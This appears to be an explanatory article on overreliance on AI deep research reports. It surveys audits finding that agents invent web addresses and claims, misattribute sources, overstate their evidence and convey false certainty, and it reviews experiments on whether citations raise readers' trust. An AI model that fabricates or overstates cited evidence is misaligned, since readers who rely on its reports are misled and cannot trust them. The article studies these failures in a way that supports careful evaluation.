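# Overreliance on long, heavily cited AI research reports

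## What is a deep research report, and what counts as relying on it too much?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, runs many web searches by itself, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Google launched its agent in December 2024, according to its page *Gemini Deep Research*. OpenAI announced a rival inside ChatGPT on 2 February 2025 in *Introducing deep research* (2025). People use these agents for market analyses, literature reviews, legal summaries and personal decisions such as which car to buy. The reports look much like the work of a paid analyst, but some of what they contain is wrong. Researchers call it overreliance when a reader accepts or acts on the wrong parts.

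### From the question to the report

Suppose a town councillor asks a deep research agent whether the town should stop charging for its buses. *Deep Research*, a survey of the technical literature (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), divides the agent's work into four stages. The agent first plans by splitting the question into smaller ones: what happened to passenger numbers in towns that abolished fares, what the change cost, and whether drivers left their cars at home. It then turns each smaller question into search queries. Next, it explores the web, opening pages and discarding irrelevant ones. What it finds shapes the next query, so a news story about one town may lead to a search for that town's financial accounts. Finally, it selects its evidence, arranges it under headings and writes the report.

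An ordinary chatbot with web access usually searches once and answers from the top few results, which takes seconds or a few minutes at most. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 article by Wong, Ong and colleagues on medical uses, puts a typical deep research run at 5 to 30 minutes. The agent searches repeatedly, which lets it find material scattered over many sites. It also makes many small decisions about which pages to open and which to drop, and the reader sees only the result.

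OpenAI published the log of one such run with its launch post, in which a researcher asked how glassy polymers absorb mixtures of gases. The agent made about 25 searches and page visits, writing a short note on its reasoning before most of them. It did not choose the four sources it would rely on until near the end, while it was laying out the sections. Today's version gives the user more control. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the agent may ask clarifying questions and then proposes a plan that the user can edit. The user can also interrupt the run or limit it to chosen websites. Google's agent also shows the user a plan, works on some sub-tasks at the same time and others in sequence, and criticises its draft several times.

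The finished report runs to several pages or more, with headings and often a summary and tables. Many sentences end with an inline citation, a number or link that opens a source, and a list collects the sources in one place. In ChatGPT, the report opens in a fullscreen window with a table of contents on the left and a list of citations on the right, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Deep Research Mode Gets a Fullscreen Document Viewer* (2026). ChatGPT also provides a history of the agent's activity and lets the user download the report as a Word or PDF file.

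A single citation in a deep research report often covers several sentences, and the reader has to guess which ones. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had to make the same guess when they wrote software for *Cited but Not Verified* to extract citations from such reports. They assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covers every uncited sentence before it in that passage, since language models commonly cite that way.

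### What OpenAI promised, and what it admitted

OpenAI said deep research could write a report "at the level of a research analyst" and do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. It said every output would be "fully documented", with clear citations that made the information easy to verify. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o, its ordinary chat model at the time, gave a quick summary, while deep research explored at length and cited each claim, so the user would get "a well-documented, verified answer" fit to use as a work product.

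Readers can easily confuse the promise that an answer is simple to verify with the stronger promise that it has already been verified. With the first, someone still has to do the checking. OpenAI makes only the weaker promise on its current help page, which says the report comes with citations or source links "so you can verify the information".

In the launch post's "Limitations" section, OpenAI said the agent could sometimes hallucinate (make up) facts or draw wrong inferences, though in the company's internal tests it did so notably less often than existing ChatGPT models. The agent might also have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour. It was weak at confidence calibration, which means matching how sure a statement sounds to how likely it is to be right, and often failed "to convey uncertainty accurately". OpenAI expected all of this to improve quickly. The post also charted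 the agent's pass rates on the company's own expert-level tasks. The chart's vertical axis ended at 20%, which seems at odds with the comparison to a research analyst. Those pass rates are for the early 2025 model and are weak evidence of how well the agents of late 2026 perform.

The admission about uncertainty is the most relevant to overreliance. Human analysts usually write differently about what they know and what they only half know, and readers use the difference to decide what to double-check. If an agent writes in the same tone throughout, readers can't use tone to tell its weak claims from its strong ones.

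Within ten days of the launch, the information systems lecturer Raffaele Ciriello wrote in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI’s new ‘deep research’ agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025) that the reports were polished but had serious flaws: missed details, trouble with recent events, and invented facts. Ciriello relied on the impressions of journalists and other early users rather than a systematic test. The software developer Simon Willison was more positive in *Deep research System Card* (2025), reporting some great results and calling the output "a very convincing report-style document", which can be read as praise or as a warning.

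Some reports deserve that confidence. Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's agent for recent biomarkers, meaning measurable signs in the body, that predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. The agent produced a table of evidence with references in under eight minutes. They compared all of it with the original publications and found no invented references and no misreporting, so a reader who rejected the table on principle would have lost accurately reported evidence. But this was a single query, and Wong and colleagues warned against expecting the same from other tasks or other systems.

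### Four things a citation may seem to show

A reader may take a citation to mean that the source exists, that it is on topic, that it supports the claim, or that the claim is true. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong on its own.

One sentence in the councillor's report, about a town invented for this example, is "Bus journeys in Eastmere rose by 12% in the year after the town abolished fares." Even if this is correct, the citation may not support it. The link may lead nowhere because the agent made up a plausible title for a passenger survey that nobody carried out. It may open a genuine page from Eastmere's transport office that is about roadworks. Or it may open the office's review of the free buses, which is on topic and contains the right number but doesn't support the claim, because 12% there is the share of passengers who said they had never taken a bus before. A claim can also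 be false even when its citation supports it. This would happen if journeys rose by only 4%, but the office's new counting machines recorded many passengers twice and the link opened a press release in which the office announced a 12% rise.

Each of these takes more work to check than the one before. A reader can click a link to see whether the page exists, and can usually tell at a glance whether it is on the topic. To check whether it supports the claim, the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence in the report. Whether the claim is true may depend on something the source does not contain, such as how the counting machines worked.

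A standard test of whether a source supports a claim comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A claim passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. The source need not contain the claim word for word. One of their examples is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives only his date of birth, in February 1943, and the album's release date, in November 1968, so the reader has to work out his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether statements are factual, which they argued would also require assessing the quality of the source.

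Later work on deep research agents takes much the same approach, though the labels can mislead. Onweller and colleagues score each citation on whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and a "fact check", which measures support for the claim rather than its truth. The fact check score is 1 if the page supports the claim or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts the claim, lacks it or leaves it uncertain. The false claim about Eastmere would pass, because the press release does contain the 12%. The link test can also fail an article that exists but is behind a paywall. In the reports they examined, the leading models' links nearly always worked, but the pages supported the claims much less often. Citation accuracy here means the share of citations whose source supports the claim, so a report could score 100% and still contain false claims.

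Citations also don't show what the agent left out. Willison thought that a reader could catch most hallucinations by checking the references, but could not easily spot "misinformation by omission", where the searches missed a crucial detail. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) treats omission as a separate fault to measure, alongside hallucination, misattribution and careless citing. Wu found that strong systems could leave out key evidence without changing their scores on the usual grading schemes. Every citation in the councillor's report may be sound even if it cites six towns where free buses worked and none where they failed.

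### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is a belief or attitude, and reliance is something a person does. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, measured the two separately in a study where people checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles. They measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often participants accepted an answer as correct. By design, about 30% of the answers were wrong.

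Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can have one without the other. The councillor may distrust the report and still paste its figures into a briefing because the meeting starts in an hour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, besides trust, that people rely on a system.

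Overreliance is accepting or acting on AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues trace these ideas to a 1997 paper on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who used the terms "misuse" and "disuse". Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires the reader to tell the two apart.

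Some arithmetic makes the difference plainer. Imagine a report with 100 claims, of which 80 are right, and four readers who treat it differently.

| Reader | Wrong claims accepted (overreliance) | Right claims rejected (underreliance) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 claims at random | 16 on average | 16 on average | 32 on average |
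| Accepts only the 80 right claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reader who rejects everything makes four times as many errors as the one who accepts everything. But rejecting everything does less harm if accepting a wrong claim is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be with drug doses.

The reader who accepts 80 claims at random knows exactly how accurate the report is and accepts exactly that share of it, yet makes more errors than the reader who accepts every claim. Knowing that a fifth of a report is wrong is of limited use without some idea of which fifth. This is why an agent's failure to convey uncertainty does so much damage, and why counting the claims people accept is not enough to tell whether they rely on a system appropriately.

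Trust in a report is a problem when it is higher or lower than the report's accuracy warrants. If 99 of 100 claims were right, a reader who accepted them all would make one error, and great trust in the report would be well founded. The same trust in a report with 60 right claims would produce 40 errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026) take a stricter view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments: someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying with it, and has not relied on it appropriately even if the results are good. That standard is reasonable for a radiologist looking at one scan, but it asks a lot of a reader who has a hundred claims to get through in a few hours.

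Most of these definitions come from research in which a person receives one piece of AI advice at a time and accepts or rejects it. Reliance on a report is harder to score because a reader may believe one paragraph, skim the next and remember only the summary, and because a sentence can be partly right.

Still, the form of deep research reports may lead readers to trust them more than their accuracy warrants. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that citations, structured answers and a confident tone all imitate expert writing, so people may mistake polish for reliability. A deep research report has all of these features, at length, whether or not its claims are right.

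## How often do the cited sources support what the report says?

The two broadest audits of deep research agents, from August 2025 and May 2026, both found citation accuracy between roughly 40% and 80%, depending on the system. Most of the evidence below comes from full reports, but a few comparisons involve shorter answers from AI search engines.

### Two grids for one report

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audits a report by turning it into two grids. The software first splits the text into statements, and a language model marks whether each one is relevant to the user's question. A pleasantry such as "That's a great question!" is not relevant. The software then downloads the full text of every source the report lists.

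Both matrices have a row for each statement and a column for each source. A tick in the citation matrix means the report cites that source for that statement, while a tick in the factual-support matrix means the source supports the statement. Software can fill in the citation matrix by reading the citation markers, but the factual-support matrix requires an LLM judge, a language model that grades text in place of a human. The judge compares every statement with every source, whether or not the report cites them together, and the whole study took about 80,000 comparisons.

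Comparing the two grids gives four measures. The right-hand column shows the scores for a small example in the paper, a report with seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports, divided by all relevant statements | 1/6 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement, divided by all citations | 4/7 |
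| Citation thoroughness | Citations whose source supports the statement, divided by all ticks in the factual-support matrix | 4/10 |
| Source necessity | Sources in the smallest set that covers every supported statement, divided by all listed sources | 3/5 |

In the example report, the cited source supports the statement in four of seven citations, a citation accuracy of 57%. Source 1 supports statement 1, source 2 supports statements 2 and 4, and source 5 supports statement 5. Statement 3 cites sources 1 and 3, but neither supports it, and statement 6 cites source 4, which doesn't support it.

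Citation accuracy does not distinguish between statements 3 and 6. Only statement 3 counts as unsupported, because no source on the list supports it. A patient reader could still find the evidence for statement 6 in another source on the list.

The factual-support matrix has ticks for ten statement-source pairs, but the report cites only four of them. For example, source 4 supports statement 1, but the report doesn't cite it there. Low thoroughness doesn't necessarily hurt readers, who can manage with one good source per claim. Low source necessity is more misleading, because sources 1, 2 and 3 cover everything the five sources support, and the other two lengthen the list without adding evidence.

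### A snapshot from August 2025

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked commercial systems 303 questions through their public websites. More than half were slanted debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed the rest. The results apply to the products as they were on 27 August 2025.

| Deep research product | Sources listed | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Source necessity |
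|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 18 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Google Gemini | 33 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% | 33.1% |
| YouChat | 57 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% | 63.2% |
| Microsoft Copilot (Think Deeper) | 4 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% | 31.2% |
| Perplexity | 8 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

Even in the best reports, which came from OpenAI's agent, one in eight relevant statements had no support in any listed source, and about one in five citations pointed to a source that didn't support the statement. The slower agent still did better than GPT-5 with ordinary web search, which left 59% of its relevant statements unsupported. Only 31% of GPT-5's citations pointed to a source that supported the statement.

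At the other companies, a larger share of statements was unsupported in the long reports than in the quick answers. The share rose from 32% in Perplexity's ordinary search to 97.5% in its deep research mode, from 23% to 90% at Microsoft, and from 31% to 75% at You.com.

There is some reason to doubt the figures at both extremes. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of those citations were accurate, the average report had three or four accurate ones. But if the judge counted fewer than a quarter of all statements as relevant, and 97.5% of the relevant ones had no support, the average report had almost no supported relevant statements. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, which seems unlikely.

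OpenAI's citation thoroughness, source necessity and share of relevant statements are all exactly 87.5%, and its unsupported share is exactly the remaining 12.5%. These are different quantities that would rarely coincide. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

The judge is another source of uncertainty, because its verdicts on a sample of 100 comparisons had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this correlation moderate and treat their results as descriptive. They also left out about 15% of the web addresses because their software couldn't open the pages. The finding that products differed a great deal is more reliable than any single percentage.

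### Working links, missing facts

In their May 2026 audit, Onweller and colleagues ran 14 language models on 130 research questions and applied the link, relevance and support tests to the citations. Every model worked inside a research agent with web search that the researchers had set up, so the results describe the models rather than the products that companies sell.

For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic. Far fewer citations supported the claims they were attached to, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations supported the claims.

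Readers who click a few links and glance at the pages learn almost nothing about whether those pages support the report. Suppose the councillor from the bus example does this with a report by GPT-5.4, looking only to see what each page is about. About 94 pages in 100 will look right, but only about half of them will support the sentence that cites them.

The fact check is strict, since it also fails a citation when the page doesn't address the claim or the judge can't tell whether it supports it. A score of 48% means that 52% of the claims failed the check, but many of those may have been true and cited to the wrong page. For the relevance check, the software cut each page to 5,000 characters, a small part of a long official report. If the fact check used the same shortened text, it would also have failed claims whose evidence came further down.

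Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching an agent could do. They capped the number of tool calls, meaning individual actions such as running a search or opening a page, at seven levels between 2 and 150. These are the fact-check scores at five of them:

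| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points, nearly four fifths of its initial value, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, just over a quarter. The average drop of 42 percentage points is given in the paper's summary as "approximately 42%". The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic throughout.

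Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because the more passages a model has to combine, the more easily it mixes up which fact came from which source. Alternatively, an agent with only two tool calls may score better because it has little material and sticks to simple claims it has just read. Either explanation fits the results, which cover only two models. Still, OpenAI's published run took about 25 steps, which is in the range where both models' scores had already fallen.

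### Web addresses that never existed

Some citations have dead links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave when answering 100 research questions. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had ever existed. If the archive had no copy, they classed the address as invented.

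Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not work, and 3% to 13% of all links were apparently invented, since a web archive had no copy of them. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these links may have pointed to real pages that it never saved.

Together, the two deep research agents in the study invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The deep research figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the links and invented 13.3% of its addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for ordinary search. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 addresses that had probably never existed. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which one or two were invented and another two or three had gone dead.

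These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and dead links seem to be the easiest kind of error to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, from as much as 16% for GPT-5.1. In the May 2026 audit, GPT-5.4 produced one failed link in 2,159. But a link checker doesn't test whether the page supports the claim. Fixing dead links therefore leaves the less visible errors in place and removes a warning sign that readers could have spotted.

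### Why the audits disagree

Studies of Perplexity's deep research product have produced very different results. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found no support for 97.5% of its relevant statements. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, found fault with only 22% of its claims, even though they had picked questions that tend to provoke errors. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks, ranks Perplexity first among seven systems for citation quality, with a score of 65%.

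Perplexity created *DRACO* and drew the tasks from its own users' requests. The top-scoring version ran on a model that did not yet exist in August 2025. Some design choices did not favour the company, though. It chose requests that had left users unhappy, and it sent a task back for revision if its own agent scored above 90% on it.

The citation quality score, which ranged from 42% to 65% across the seven systems, mainly measures whether a report cites the right primary documents. For each task, experts listed about 39 things that a good report should do or avoid, including about five that concern citations. The score is the share of available points that a report earned on those citation items. A report could cite all the right documents and still attach them to the wrong sentences. Perplexity's top version scored 90% for presentation, compared with 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for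 citation quality.

Auditors also differ on which sentences to test. According to *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for such reports, citation checkers typically test only sentences that carry their own citation and ignore claims that rely on an earlier one. Onweller and colleagues also test the uncited sentences before a citation. If a citation was meant to cover only the last sentence, their method will record failures that a sentence-by-sentence check would not. When a cited page is unreadable, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues leave it out, whereas *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an audit of investment reports by Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, uses a second model to search the web for the source.

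The choice of judge can affect scores as much as any of these factors. *DRACO* used three language models to grade the same reports. The top system's overall score was 50.4 with GPT-5.2 as judge, 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all three judges ranked it first. A ranking within one audit is therefore more trustworthy than a percentage from it, and comparing percentages from two audits is a poor way to tell which system is better.

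The three audits found roughly similar failure rates for their best performers: 21% of citations in August 2025, 23% of citations in May 2026, and 22% of claims in the audit by Zhan and colleagues. The match is partly luck, since the audits measure different things, but none of them found a system that was right 90% of the time.

### Where the errors enter

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, the agent may have made the claim up, or it may have found good evidence and cited something else. Zhan and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking each such claim against everything the agent retrieved. They call it misattribution if an uncited document supports the claim, and fabrication if nothing the agent retrieved does.

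Across six agents, 10% to 15% of claims were classed as fabricated and 7% to 21% as misattributed. OpenAI's agent fabricated claims about twice as often as it misattributed them, while an open-source agent from Salesforce did the reverse. The counts include claims from the agents' working notes as well as their final reports, and the questions were difficult, which raises the rates.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems, whose internal notes can be inspected, and traced errors back to the step that introduced them. In each system, a searcher agent condenses the pages it finds, a researcher agent turns this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as players pass it along.

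Their method tests each agent only against the material it received. Suppose that the researcher's notes on the invented town of Eastmere contain three sentences: journeys rose by 4%, with a citation to the transport office's count; car traffic did not fall, with a citation to a traffic survey; and drivers liked the scheme, with no citation. The orchestrator can then go wrong in four ways:

- It writes that journeys rose by 40%, which the notes do not support. This is a hallucination.
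- It repeats that drivers liked the scheme, although the notes gave no source for it.
- It reports the 4% rise correctly but drops the citation.
- It writes "Journeys rose by 4% but car traffic did not fall" and cites only the transport office's count.

In the last case, the agent merged two sourced sentences and dropped one of the sources, so a reader who opens the remaining link will find nothing about cars. The sentence may be true, but the citation will still count as a failure in an audit.

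In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In MS-Agent, a rival system, 99% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors. Some of its reports cited the internal reference numbers of another agent's notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

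Combining sources seems to be harder than summarising them one at a time. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarises one page at a time, made mistakes in fewer than 1% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled. AI-Q's searcher, which summarises all the pages from a search together, made mistakes in 62%. The two run on different models, so the number of pages summarised at once may not explain the whole difference.

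The strength of the model also matters. The third system, TrajectoryKit, uses a much smaller model at every step, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it. A reader cannot tell this from a lost citation, where the sentence may still be true.

A simple fix gives some support to this account. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose modestly, from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information helped about as much. The tracing covered only 20 research questions, and commercial agents may make errors at other stages.

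### Newer models overstate their sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for a subtler fault than a missing fact. A report "smooths" its evidence when its conclusion is stronger or broader than its sources allow. One report stated that a technique for training AI across separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data, but the cited research showed only that the technique can reduce the problem.

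Singha Roy and colleagues' software extracts the main conclusions from a report and searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports, limits or contradicts each one. An LLM judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across four sets of questions |
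|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (two versions) with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These percentages cover only the main conclusions and check each one against every cited document, so they aren't comparable with citation accuracy and can't show whether citations have become more accurate since May 2026. They do suggest that outright invention is rare in the conclusions of current commercial systems. At most 2% of conclusions received the worst score, which includes pure hallucination, and most of the problems were exaggerations.

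The judge may be too severe. A human annotator scored a sample of the same conclusions and gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those that the judge had scored 3 or more. The task is difficult for people too, and two annotators gave exactly the same score only 58% of the time.

This is partly because the models had barely read their sources. Luna, a version of GPT-5.6, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two thirds of their reports, they opened none of the cited pages. Luna relied almost entirely on extracts returned by a search tool, typically fewer than 600 characters long. An extract may include a study's main finding but leave out the conditions under which it doesn't hold.

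Singha Roy and colleagues then had the two models write their reports again, this time giving them the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. The reports kept much the same conclusions but added the missing conditions, which made them up to 40% longer.

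### When the source itself is wrong

A report can pass all these tests and still mislead if its source is wrong. For example, a report might repeat the 12% rise that Eastmere's transport office got from its faulty counting machines, and link to the office's press release. It would get a tick in both of the *DeepTRACE* grids, and it wouldn't have exaggerated what the press release said.

Singha Roy and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which a single misleading document led agents to false conclusions in their final reports.

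*Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the source's reliability. Two benchmarks from November 2026 do at least judge whether a citation supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026) gives one verdict on whether the original citation supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does, and either verdict can be "partial".

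*AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial questions, labels each claim as grounded or ungrounded in the material the agent collected, and separately as verified, unverified or refuted. The claim that Eastmere's bus journeys rose 12% would be labelled grounded, but it would also be labelled refuted if the auditor found out about the counting machines.

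## Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

A citation can make a claim more convincing without supporting it. In two experiments, members of the public trusted AI answers slightly more when they had citations. In the larger experiment, people trusted an answer with one bad link about as much as one without any bad links. Researchers who compared answers to scientific questions seem to have been more discerning. All of this evidence comes from short or medium-length answers, some only three sentences long, rather than full deep research reports.

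### Three sentences and a random link

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people in March 2024 to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut each one to at most three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five, and also randomized whether the citations were relevant or were random links left over from other participants' questions.

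Answers received an average rating of 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation added 0.37 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but the other four made no reliable difference.

GPT-4 wrote each answer first, and the software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. The experiment compares on-topic links with off-topic ones, so it can't show whether readers notice when an on-topic page fails to support a claim.

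Ding and colleagues have only thin evidence for the claim in their paper's summary that citations raised trust even when they were random. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.394 points to the trust rating. Random citations scored 0.268 points lower than relevant ones, and so 0.126 points higher than no citations. The researchers do not test whether this 0.126-point gap could be due to chance, and a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that it could. They compared random citations with no citations directly only once, using cited answers whose citations participants had checked. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

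The analysis also treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them. A generally trusting person will give ten high ratings, so the results look more certain than they are.

It isn't clear why participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Each citation appeared only as a bracketed number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for about a tenth of the answers that had citations. If the random citations had lowered trust only in those answers, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points on average to lower the overall average by 0.268. The ratings of checked answers with random citations were much higher than such a fall would imply. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

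Participants who checked citations also gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues expected this, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to repair a car unsupervised. Checking may have lowered participants' trust, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to check, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to do so.

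Another of their analyses counts against the idea that checking caused the drop. After participants checked a citation, their ratings of the next three answers did not change significantly. Those ratings should have fallen if seeing an irrelevant web address had reduced trust in the chatbot. But participants checked only 193 answers in the whole study, so the analysis could have missed a modest drop. A better test would ask a random half of the participants to open the links.

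### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. The sample broadly matched the US population in gender and ethnicity but had too few people over 65. Everyone saw answers to the same nine queries, including whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers were two or three short paragraphs from Google's AI search summaries.

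Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score after reversing the bias scale. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with an interested friend. Of the participants, 814 saw only the text, and another 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Differences in what the answers said therefore cannot explain a gap between the two groups, as they might in the study by Ding and colleagues, where everyone asked different questions.

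The references raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12, both less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled the group labels to see how often chance alone would produce gaps at least this large. It did so about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing. The effect is probably real but small, and when they analysed each query separately, it was statistically significant for only three of the nine.

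To test the effect of bad references, the researchers replaced one link in some of the answers. The replacement was a dead link for five of the queries and a working link to an irrelevant page for two. Each participant in the reference group saw a bad link in three answers, chosen at random. Trust was 0.02 points lower and willingness to share was 0.01 points lower for answers with a bad link, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

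The result is more convincing for dead links than for links to irrelevant pages. The estimate for irrelevant pages comes from only two queries and is so imprecise that such a link could have removed the whole benefit of references. This matters for deep research reports, where dead links are becoming rare and the usual problem is a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Li and Aral left the remaining two queries out of the bad-link comparison because Google's own answers already contained errors, so these queries happen to test how citations affect trust in a wrong answer. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included advice to increase spending and cut taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. The inflation query was one of the three where references significantly raised both trust and willingness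 to share, so people trusted a partly wrong answer more when it came with a citation that could have exposed the mistake.

This is the clearest case in either experiment of citations adding undeserved trust, but it is only one query. Ding and colleagues also didn't record whether their chatbot's answers were right, so some of the extra trust in their study may have been deserved.

### What happens when two answers compete

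Preference data records which of two AI answers a person chose. It covers far more questions than an experiment can, and developers use it to rank and train their models. If people favour answers with many citations regardless of what the sources contain, models trained on their choices may learn to add citations that don't support their answers.

Researchers usually analyse these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every AI system a strength score and uses the gap between two scores to predict which system will win. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

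P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is about 2.718. Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a system that is one point ahead has a 73% chance. The software tries different scores until it finds the set that best fits the votes.

To study citations, researchers add a term for the difference between the two answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + c × d)))

Here d measures how many more citations A's answer has than B's, on a standardised scale, and c is a coefficient the software estimates from the votes. If c is positive, the answer with more citations wins more often than the strength of the two systems would predict. For example, if the systems are equally strong, c is 0.2 and A's answer is one unit ahead on citations, A's chance of winning is 55% instead of 50%.

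*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to about 12,000 votes from a public website. Visitors asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that an answer one unit ahead on this measure had a 55% chance of winning.

In about 780 conversations, an LLM judge compared each claim with the page it cited and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so the two kinds helped an answer almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

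Many of the irrelevant citations would have been hard for a voter to spot without reading the cited page closely. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected them, they found sources only loosely related to the claim, invented connections, and claims that differed subtly from the page's content. Auditors find much the same faults in deep research reports.

Voters did seem to respond to which websites an answer cited, slightly favouring technical sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavouring Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old to cover current events. If so, these voters had sensible preferences about sources, even though they didn't separate supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

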